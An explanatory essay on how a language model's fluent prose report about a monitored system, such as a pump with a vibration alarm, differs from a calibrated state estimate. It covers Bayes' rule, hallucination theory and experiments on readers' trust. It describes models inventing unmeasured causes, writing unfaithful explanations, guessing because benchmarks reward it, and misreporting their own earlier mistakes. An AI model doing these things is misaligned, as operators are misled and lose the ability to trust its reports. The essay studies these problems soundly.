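# Separating a Language Model's Narrative from Its State Estimate

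## What a state estimate is and what a narrative adds

State estimation means working out the condition of something from indirect measurements. An engineer infers the condition of a pump's sealed bearing from vibration readings, and a doctor infers whether a patient has a deep infection from blood tests. Control engineers have used mathematical models for this since about 1960. Language models now do part of this work by reading the measurements and writing a report in ordinary prose. The report usually mixes a judgement about the present condition with a story about how it came about, and the two can rest on very different amounts of data.

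The monitored system is the thing whose condition someone wants to know, such as a machine, a cloud service, a patient or another AI model. Its state is its true condition, which people usually don't observe directly. An observation is an input that depends on the state, such as a measurement, a log line or an image. A state estimate is a probability, or a value with its uncertainty, assigned to the state based on the observations. The narrative is the generated prose that describes or explains the state.

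In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) write the estimate as b_t(s) = P(S_t = s | h_t), the probability that the system is in state s at time t, given the history h_t of everything done to it and observed from it so far. Each new observation updates the estimate in two steps. The first moves the old probabilities forward to allow for changes in the state since the last reading, such as bearing wear. The second reweights them by how probable the new reading is in each state. Both steps are needed, in that order. An earlier version of their algorithm omitted the first step, which generally gives wrong probabilities when the state can change between readings.

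Some systems keep only a point estimate, the single most probable state. *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (Bishop, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses point estimates for software that operates phone apps. The software's input is a noisy text description of the screen, which may not show whether the last tap registered. A point estimate is compact, but it omits the second most probable state and the difference in probability between the two.

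Medicine shows why observation and state need separate names. In *Generated Context versus Governed State*, Pissarra and Souza (2026) point out that a patient's record contains what clinicians decided to measure, which is never a neutral sample of the patient's condition. They also give every estimate two dates, the date it is about and the date someone made it. A discharge summary that arrives in February can change the estimate of the patient's condition in January. The paper comes from a company that builds such record systems. It is conceptual and claims no empirical results, but these distinctions don't depend on any.

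### A pump with a vibration alarm

A pump's bearing has a 10% probability of a fault before anyone looks at the sensors. A vibration alarm has an 80% probability of sounding if there is a fault and a 20% probability if there is none. The alarm sounds. How probable is a fault now?

Bayes' rule answers this, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this form:

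odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For an alarm, that is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds before the alarm are 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

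Counting pumps gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such pumps, 100 have a faulty bearing, and 80 of those set off the alarm. Of the 900 healthy pumps, 180 also set it off. So 80 of the 260 alarms come from faulty bearings. If the alarm had stayed silent, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, and the probability of a fault would have fallen to about 3%.

The estimate after the alarm is therefore 31% fault and 69% no fault. A point estimate would be "no fault", but an inspection could still be worthwhile, depending on the costs. If an inspection reliably finds a fault, it is worthwhile whenever missing one would cost more than 9/4 times as much as a needless inspection. Calculating this threshold requires the probabilities, which the point estimate leaves out.

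Now suppose that a language model receives the alarm and writes this (an invented example):

> Advanced wear in the drive-end bearing triggered the vibration alarm on pump 4. Lubricant breakdown during last month's high-load running has damaged the outer race, and vibration has risen steadily as a result. The bearing should be replaced at the next planned stop.

The paragraph reads like the work of a competent engineer, but it omits the 69% and any hint that most alarms of this kind come from healthy pumps. Instead, it gives a cause that nobody measured. The input contained no lubricant sample, load history or inspection of the outer race. It also had no vibration trend, since an alarm is either on or off. Replacing the bearing might still be the right decision, but an operator can't use the paragraph to check.

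### Fluent, plausible, grounded, faithful

Four words for the quality of a text are easy to confuse, but any one of them can apply to a text when the others don't.

Fluency is how easily a text reads, whether or not it is true. For example, "Damage to the outer race" reads just as smoothly when the outer race is undamaged.

Plausibility is how well an account fits what a reader already expects. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the plausibility of an explanation of a model's output as how convincing the explanation is to people. Poor lubrication ruins bearings, so a maintenance engineer will find lubricant breakdown a plausible cause of bearing damage even though nobody has tested the lubricant.

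A statement is grounded if the model's input supports it. In the pump paragraph, "The alarm on pump 4 sounded" is grounded, but nothing in the input supports "last month's high-load running". *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a strict version of this test to answers about a supplied document, in which a whole response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim that carries information. The pump paragraph would fail because it contains several. Even the figure of 31% is grounded only if the input included the prior and the two alarm rates.

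A grounded answer can still be false. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) separates groundedness from truth by giving models a text that implies the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so that "Rome" is grounded but false. Similarly, if a sensor on a pump is loose, a report can match the sensor's readings perfectly even though they barely reflect the bearing's condition.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Suppose the model wrote "bearing wear" because the file it read was named "bearing_replacement", but cited the vibration as its reason. That explanation is unfaithful even if the bearing is worn. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers instead call an output faithful when it agrees with the user's input, which is closer to what "grounded" means above.

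Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, however carefully they read it, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. An unfaithful explanation can still help people decide. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in legal settings, such as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

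### How a language model writes the report

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}). The software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A few dozen repetitions produce a paragraph like the one about the pump.

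The model's token probabilities are probabilities of text. If the model assigns "bearing" a probability of 0.9 after the words "the alarm on pump 4 reflects wear in the", then "bearing" is a very likely next word in a sentence of that kind. This doesn't mean pump 4 has a 90% chance of a worn bearing, because the earlier words already state that the alarm reflects wear, and every later token has to fit a text in which wear is a fact.

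Jacovi and colleagues note that learning to predict the next token can teach a model a good deal about the world, but that it rewards generally plausible text rather than directly rewarding accuracy. Later training can improve accuracy. *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2022) describes a typical result from models that are small by present standards: readable sentences that contradict the situation set out in the input. Training or prompting the models to explicitly represent the state of the people and objects in a text improved coherence by 4 to 11%. The gain suggests that tracking the state is a separate task, and that a model can write fluently without doing it well.

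A current model can do the pump calculation. It may work through the odds in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering) or pass the numbers to a calculator, and then write "31%". But it generates "31%" the same way it generates "lubricant breakdown". It can produce the estimate and the story in one pass, and nothing in the finished text marks which words are based on the alarm and which are based on what such reports usually say. The model can add labels or citations if the prompt asks for them, but it generates those as text too.

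The network may still contain an estimate. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text containing a hidden variable with eight possible states. Using 4,000 documents, they fitted a linear formula to turn the model's internal activations into the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states. On 1,000 further documents, the formula recovered the probabilities with some noise. So something like a state estimate can form inside a language model that nobody set up to report one. The researchers could find it because they had planted the variable and could compute the right probabilities. A pump operator has no correct probabilities to compare against. Pissarra and Souza describe the practical difficulty: "The representation may exist; the object does not." The activations are gone when the call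 ends, so a hospital cannot look them up, date them or correct them.

### Where the estimate and the story get confused

The confusion can arise when the model writes, when a person reads, and when another program reads.

A model may write a story in place of an estimate, as in the pump paragraph. Chattopadhayay and Halder trace this to the usual practice of running language models over a growing transcript of events. They write that chain-of-thought prompting and longer inputs accumulate text but not probability mass. A proper estimate carries its probabilities forward from one reading to the next, whereas the model has to recover them from the transcript every time. They propose a consistency test, in which two histories that imply the same probabilities should lead to the same behaviour. If the same sensor automatically triggers the log lines "VIB ALARM 1" and "vibration alarm, please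 check bearing", the two lines have the same likelihood ratio, yet a model may respond to them with quite different paragraphs. The symptoms they list are committing early, while the evidence is still ambiguous, and collapsing onto one hypothesis after a single informative observation. Their argument shows that nothing in the usual set-up guarantees consistency, but it does not show that a given model is inconsistent on a given task. Their remedy is to compute the probabilities in a separate module and give the model only the result.

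A reader may take the story as support for the estimate. An engineer sees the 31%, reads a convincing story about the outer race, and concludes that a fault is more likely than not. The story is based only on the alarm, which the 31% already includes, so she has counted the alarm twice. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model decided, and can leave users with unjustified confidence in the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers are plausible by default because of how developers train the models. If that is right, a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Expertise may not protect the reader, since Jacovi and Goldberg cite work in which even experts trusted explanations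 too much.

Finally, a later program or model may take the story as input. Bishop and colleagues designed their phone software to work this way. At each step, a language model writes down what the last action did, what the screen shows, how far the task has got, whether anything went wrong and whether the job is complete. Some of these sentences go into the prompts for later steps. Agents with written estimates completed up to 1.6 times as many tasks as agents without them. But when human annotators checked a sample of 40 tasks, they found the model's account of its own earlier mistakes correct only about 77% of the time, and the next prompt included the account without that figure.

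The pump paragraph could be passed on in the same way. A scheduling program reads it and orders a bearing, and someone files the text in the maintenance log. A month later, another model reads "advanced wear in the drive-end bearing" in the log and treats the phrase as something an inspector saw.

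## Why a plausible account is weak evidence: the argument from probability

A report is evidence, so Bayes' rule applies to it. The report's own likelihood ratio determines how much the pump paragraph should change an engineer's estimate.

### The likelihood ratio of fluency

Suppose someone runs the model on thousands of pumps and then opens every bearing. The reports read smoothly for 99% of the faulty bearings and 99% of the healthy ones. The likelihood ratio of a smooth report is therefore 0.99 / 0.99 = 1, so a smooth report doesn't change the odds of a fault. A reader who put the probability of a fault at 10% before reading the report should keep it there, as should a reader who put it at 31% after hearing the alarm.

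The ratio is probably above 1 for reports by people, which gives readers some reason to expect the same of a language model's reports. A technician who never looked at the pump has little to write, so a detailed and assured report suggests that the technician found something. But a language model can write the same detail about a bearing whatever condition the bearing is in.

How well a report reads doesn't show how strong its evidence is, because the same story, word for word, can carry different weight depending on when the model writes it. Suppose a manager can't see the alarm panel and gets only the report. If the model writes the wear story whenever the alarm sounds and at no other time, the story is as informative as the alarm. Its likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the manager's estimate of a fault from 10% to 31%. If the model also writes the story half the time when the alarm is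 silent, it appears for 90% of faulty bearings and 60% of healthy ones. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the estimate should rise only to 14%. If the model writes the story every time, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 10%.

### Why rewording cannot add information

No way of writing the report can push that ratio above 4, which is the ratio of the alarm itself. This is an instance of a general result, the data-processing inequality:

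I(S; N) ≤ I(S; O)

S is the state (faulty or not), O is all the observations in the model's input, and N is the narrative. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much learning either X or Y reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin, and it is zero when X and Y are independent.

The inequality holds when the narrative depends on the state only through the observations. Two pumps that give the model the same input must have the same chance of getting any particular report, even if only one has a worn bearing. Choosing tokens at random doesn't violate this condition, because the random numbers are independent of the bearing's condition.

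Before the alarm is checked, the uncertainty about whether the pump has a fault is about 0.47 bits. This is less than the 1 bit for a fair coin toss because a fault is already improbable. Learning whether the alarm has sounded removes about 0.10 bits on average, which is the most information about the fault that any report based only on the alarm can carry. The report with the ratio of 1.5 carries about 0.03 bits.

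The proof takes two lines. The information that O and N together give about S can be split in either order:

I(S; O, N) = I(S; O) + I(S; N | O) = I(S; N) + I(S; O | N)

The term I(S; N | O) is the information the narrative adds about the state for someone who already has the observations. It is zero because, once the input is fixed, the text does not depend on the state. The last term cannot be negative, so I(S; N) cannot exceed I(S; O). The first half of the line also gives I(S; O, N) = I(S; O), which matters more to the engineer at the panel. The alarm and the paragraph together give her exactly as much information about the bearing as the alarm alone.

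Translating the report, summarising it or expanding it to ten pages adds steps after O, which can lose information about the bearing but cannot create any. The same is true of having a second model review the report without new input. If the model queries a temperature sensor before it writes, the new reading becomes part of O and the limit rises.

### Counting the alarm twice

An engineer who takes the story about the outer race as support for the 31% is treating it as a second alarm. She multiplies the odds by 4 again:

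1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, which is a probability of 16/25, or 64%

Her answer of 64% would be right if the pump had two alarms that erred independently of each other and both had sounded, but only one alarm sounded. With two alarms, 64 of the 100 faulty pumps would have set off both, and so would 36 of the 900 healthy ones, so 64 of the 100 pumps that set off both would be faulty.

The mistake can change what she does, because an inspection now seems worthwhile if missing a fault is only 9/16 as bad as inspecting needlessly, when it should have to be 9/4 times as bad. The error compounds if a shift summary repeats the story and she counts that as well. One alarm has then raised the odds to 64/9 and the probability to 88%.

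The story's details should have made her more doubtful of it. "The bearing is faulty because the lubricant broke down" cannot be more probable than "the bearing is faulty". If a third of bearing faults come from lubricant breakdown and the alarm responds equally to all of them, the longer claim has a probability of about 10%. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the tendency to rate the longer claim as more probable.

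### Why training produces confident errors

The likelihood ratio of 1 has so far been an assumption. Research on hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that a model generates) gives reasons to expect confident text even when the model lacks the facts.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the original result. It concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text and have had no later training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". The same team's peer-reviewed version is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Its main inequality is

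err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's generated texts that are errors. The plausible texts are divided into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. err_iiv is the error rate on an "Is-It-Valid" test, in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The model counts as accepting a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above this threshold and the share of training text that does. It is a weak measure of calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Training on text prediction tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its score just by rescaling its probabilities.

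The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much an error counts in the test with how much it counts in the model's output. Each error in E makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the test wrongly accepts one, the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the test's. The two subtracted terms account for valid texts that the test wrongly rejects.

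A base model therefore generates errors wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones. Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and other people's birthdays don't help predict it. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate is at least about the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the training text is correct. Facts that appear once serve as a proxy for those that never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because these appear many times in the training text.

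The cause of the damage in the pump report resembles a birthday because there are many plausible wrong answers, and no training text records what happened to pump 4 last month. This is only an analogy, since the theorem concerns facts that the training text could have contained. The inequality doesn't help with the simpler question of whether the bearing is faulty, because with one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is at least 1, which cancels the rest of the bound. The result is therefore more relevant to the model's explanation of the damage than to its verdict on the bearing.

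Later work has qualified the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination varies with one-off facts and calibration. They relied only on the qualitative relationship because the coefficients differed so much between models and datasets. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough, although a further assumption removes the dependence on corpus size. One-off facts also don't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

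None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Post-training is supposed to teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing always has the higher expected score. The answer "no fault" to the pump question would earn 0.69 points on average, while the correct state estimate, "31% fault, 69% no fault", would normally earn 0. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could still rank an admission of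 ignorance below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks first. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks first, with −5 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.

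Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and neither "fault" at 31% nor "no fault" at 69% is likely enough to justify answering. In February 2026 they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points all four had negative scores, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. The questions were trivia, and newer models may do better. Still, the result shows that models can be overconfident even when the prompt states the penalty for an error.

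Grading may also affect how much detail a model supplies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward used in later training favours length and confidence over accuracy, the model will shift towards detailed fabrications. This leaves open how far any particular developer's rewards have this flaw.

These pressures make confident accounts common even when the model lacks the facts, which brings the likelihood ratio of such an account closer to 1. They don't determine the ratio for a given model and task. If a model reliably abstained when its input contained too little information, its confident accounts would be stronger evidence.

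### Readers who cannot use the raw data

A mechanic may learn nothing from a vibration recording with 50,000 samples, but the sentence "this pattern suggests damage to the outer race" could tell him a great deal. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits the narrative to the information in the recording, because the recording can contain far more than the mechanic can extract. Much of the practical value of language models in monitoring comes from putting that information into a form people can use.

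How much he should learn depends on how often the model writes that sentence for each kind of bearing. The table gives three invented cases, all starting from a 10% probability of a fault.

| Faulty bearings that get the sentence | Healthy bearings that get it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fault after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7% | 10 | 53% |
| 70% | 35% | 2 | 18% |
| 70% | 70% | 1 | 10% |

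In the top row, the sentence is better evidence than the simple alarm was, but in the bottom row it is worthless, even though the model "detects" just as many faults. The mechanic can't tell which row he is in from the sentence, or from the recording, which he can't interpret. He needs the two percentages from earlier cases in which someone opened the bearing.

### Knowledge the reader lacks

A model's report may also contain general information about pumps that the reader doesn't have. Suppose it includes the claim that on this make of pump the alarm sounds for only 5% of healthy bearings, not 20%. If that is true, the alarm's likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 and the probability of a fault is 64%. Double counting produced the same figure, but here the lower false alarm rate justifies it.

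The extra sentence corrects the reader's view of what the existing observation of pump 4 means, without adding a new observation. If K is the background knowledge, the limit becomes I(S; N) ≤ I(S; O, K), and a reader who lacks K can gain from a report that supplies it. She should then replace the old ratio with the corrected one. If she multiplies by 4 for the alarm and by 16 for the explanation, she again counts the same observation twice.

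She also has to decide whether to believe the 5%. The theory of one-off facts helps a little. A model is likely to be right that poor lubrication ruins bearings, because that fact appears in many texts. A false-alarm rate for one make of pump may appear in a single manual or nowhere, so a model is more likely to invent it. But the rate applies to a whole class of pumps, unlike the story about last month's running, so she can look it up or test it on past alarms.

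### Inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers hold that how well a claim explains the evidence is a guide to whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an everyday example. You know that Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, but someone tells you they have just been jogging together. You conclude that they have made up, because that best explains the jogging. Scientists reason this way too. Two astronomers proposed an eighth planet to explain the irregular orbit of Uranus, and the discovery of Neptune followed. If good explanations tend to be true, how well the pump paragraph explains the alarm might be some evidence for it.

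Bas van Fraassen, a critic of this kind of inference, objects that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be "the best of a bad lot". The pump paragraph contains only one explanation, and doesn't mention a loose sensor or the possibility that the alarm sounded on a healthy pump. The probability of a false alarm is 69%, even though it is a dull explanation with no mechanism.

Van Fraassen also argues that a more informative theory has more ways of being false, so it can't be more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is obvious only when one theory extends another, and that rival scientific theories usually don't extend one another. The reply is fair, but van Fraassen's argument does apply to the pump paragraph, which extends "the bearing is faulty" by adding a cause, a time and a location.

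His other argument concerns rules that give a bonus in probability to the better explanation. Such a rule either agrees with Bayes' rule, and is redundant, or departs from it, and can lead its user to accept a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. Igor Douven, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, replies that in simulations some rules with a bonus reached a high probability for the true hypothesis faster than Bayes' rule did, on average, and that this speed might be worth the risk of bad bets. But these rules still need evidence, and a paragraph written from a single alarm adds none beyond the alarm itself.

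Peter Lipton offered a more modest defence, arguing that explanatory considerations help people choose the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule when they have no statistics. An engineer with no failure records could sensibly give wear a higher prior than sabotage because wear explains more of what bearings do. But if she uses such considerations to set the prior and the alarm's likelihood ratio, and then raises her estimate again because the report explains the alarm well, she has counted the same consideration twice.

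*The Art of Abduction*, a review of Douven's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists simplicity, scope, internal coherence and coherence with background knowledge among the usual criteria for a good explanation. A model trained on a great deal of explanatory prose can write a story that meets most of these criteria whatever the condition of the bearing. Trust in testimony has a similar weakness. On one view, people are right to believe an informant because the best explanation of what he tells them is normally that he has good grounds for believing it. A model's sentence has a competing explanation, which is that text of this kind usually continues that way.

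According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all defences of this kind of inference so far appeal to empirical evidence that it has been reliable. A defender should therefore want the same kind of evidence about a particular model's explanations. An engineer could collect past reports on pumps whose alarm had sounded, ask colleagues to grade the explanations without knowing the outcome, and compare the grades with what mechanics found. If 30% of the reports on faulty bearings and 15% of those on healthy ones got the top grade, a top grade would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in addition to the alarm's, and would justify raising the probability of a faulty bearing from 31% to 47%. That result would also mean that the model had another input that depended on the bearing, such as a load history. If the model wrote the reports from the alarm alone, the two percentages could differ only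 by chance.

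## Experiments on readers: what explanations do to belief

Probability theory determines how far a report should move a reader's estimate, but finding out how far it actually does requires studying people. Psychologists had part of the answer decades before language models existed.

### Detail, explanation and ease of reading

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave participants a description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second.

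The second statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

since P(B given A) is at most 1. Most of the students had therefore committed the conjunction fallacy. Adding feminism makes Linda sound more like the woman in the description, while making the statement less likely to be true.

Medical training didn't prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked more than a hundred internists about cases such as a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Most judged that the patient was more likely to have both breathlessness and partial paralysis than to have partial paralysis. Breathlessness is typical of such a clot and paralysis isn't, so the pair sounds more like the disease than paralysis does. Across five cases, about 90% of the answers contained this error.

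Participants made fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error.

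Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) objected in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* that many participants take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case their answers needn't be illogical. This is a reasonable defence of the participants, but the same reading is a problem in reports. An operator who hears "probably lubricant breakdown" in that sense is judging how plausible the explanation is when she needs to know its probability.

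Explaining a claim can also raise belief in it. Derek Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people who explained or imagined a possible outcome generally judged it more likely than people who hadn't. For example, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 election thought his victory more probable, and imagining Gerald Ford winning had the same effect on judgments of Ford's chances. Koehler proposes that explaining a hypothesis requires temporarily treating it as true, which affects how a person reads the evidence and what else she looks for. Explaining the opposite outcome can weaken the effect. Most of these experiments had people produce the explanation themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about people who read one.

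In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) found that people were somewhat more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the text colour was easier to read against the background. There is more evidence for the effect of repetition. *The Truth About the Truth*, a meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010), found that repeating a statement raised its judged truth by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. These experiments mostly used trivia that participants couldn't check. A manager who reads the same unverified cause in a report and again in the shift summary is in the same position.

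Researchers found similar effects with automated systems before language models wrote the explanations. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), a study of AI that translates computer code, summarises two of these findings. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people lost trust in an automated system after seeing it make mistakes, but that telling them why it might make mistakes restored their trust and reliance, even when they weren't warranted. Ehrlich and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation if it came with a good reason.

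### More confidence without more accuracy

Language models can give a good reason, of any length, for almost any answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects readers, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and called the difference the calibration gap. They also compared how well people and the model could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and called that difference the discrimination gap.

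People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that the experiments had 301 participants and that longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In terms of the pump example, the extra sentences had a likelihood ratio close to 1, but readers treated the ratio as higher.

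A small experiment shows the same split within one decision. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Each student answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced a specialised vision model.

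| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy with little change in their confidence. The explanation raised confidence by a modest 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but accuracy stayed about the same. With 27 students, a small gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The results also combine the paragraphs with the heat maps, so they don't isolate the effect of prose.

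Koch describes a randomized experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI stopped helping, and giving people immediate feedback on their answers only partly reduced it. If this carries over to a control room, months of confident reports from a model could make an operator more confident in her own reading of the vibration data.

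### Following the model when it is wrong

Confidence matters most when it leads someone to accept a false answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested for this effect with 320 people recruited online. Each participant made 20 judgements about either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Before each judgement, they saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, and afterwards they learned whether they were right. One group received no explanation of the prediction, while the others read one written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

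Before collecting data, the researchers registered three hypotheses. They expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, make people follow the AI more often, and weaken the link between how confident people were and how often they were right.

The results supported only part of this. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = .44, meaning differences at least this large would occur 44% of the time if the explanations had no effect). Explanations did affect how often people followed the AI (p = .03), but neutral explanations produced the clearest increase. The extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Explanation style had no clear effect on the link between confidence and accuracy.

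People can follow a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming measurably more accurate. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 points on its correct predictions and lose 1.5 on its errors, a net gain of 2 points that is hard to detect. Marusich and colleagues found that the extra reliance fell on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and that people who saw only the prediction were better at choosing when to follow it. Because this analysis was not planned in advance, the result needs to be repeated, but it is what we would expect if explanations of right and wrong predictions read equally well.

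Cohen and colleagues compared explanations directly with probabilities in a second RAVEN experiment. They put 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or a probability for every answer option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

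When the AI was wrong, students given written explanations rejected its answer and found the right one in about 13 of 80 cases (16.2%). Students given probabilities did so in 30 of 80 (37.5%). The test across all four AI-assisted groups gave p = .055, just above the usual threshold of .05, and the current version of the paper treats the difference as descriptive. The four groups' overall accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students working alone scored 24.6%.

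Even if the gap is real, something other than the format may have caused it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations in one group, while the specialised vision model supplied the answers and probabilities in the other. The two models may have made different kinds of mistake, some easier to spot. The probabilities also showed the AI's second choice, which the paragraph did not. This could have helped a student who doubted the first choice, since recovery counted only if she picked the correct option. The vision model often spread its probability over several options, which would have made its uncertainty visible.

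The same probabilities could be useful to a program, without a reader interpreting them. After the experiment, the researchers calculated that accepting the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and using the student's answer otherwise, would have given 69.5% accuracy. The calculation reused answers from students who had already seen the probabilities, so the rule has not been tested on a new group. The rule also depends on numbers that a prose explanation normally leaves out.

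### Explanations that a reader can check

Written explanations did much better on a different task. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers again chose questions so that it was right on six out of ten.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
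|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students who read the model's explanations were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%. They followed its correct answers more often and caught more of its mistakes, so they weren't simply trusting it more. Still, they failed to correct over half of its wrong answers. The paper gives the same test statistic for recovery from the model's mistakes as for accuracy, which may be a copying error. The lead in accuracy, though, was significant against each of the other groups.

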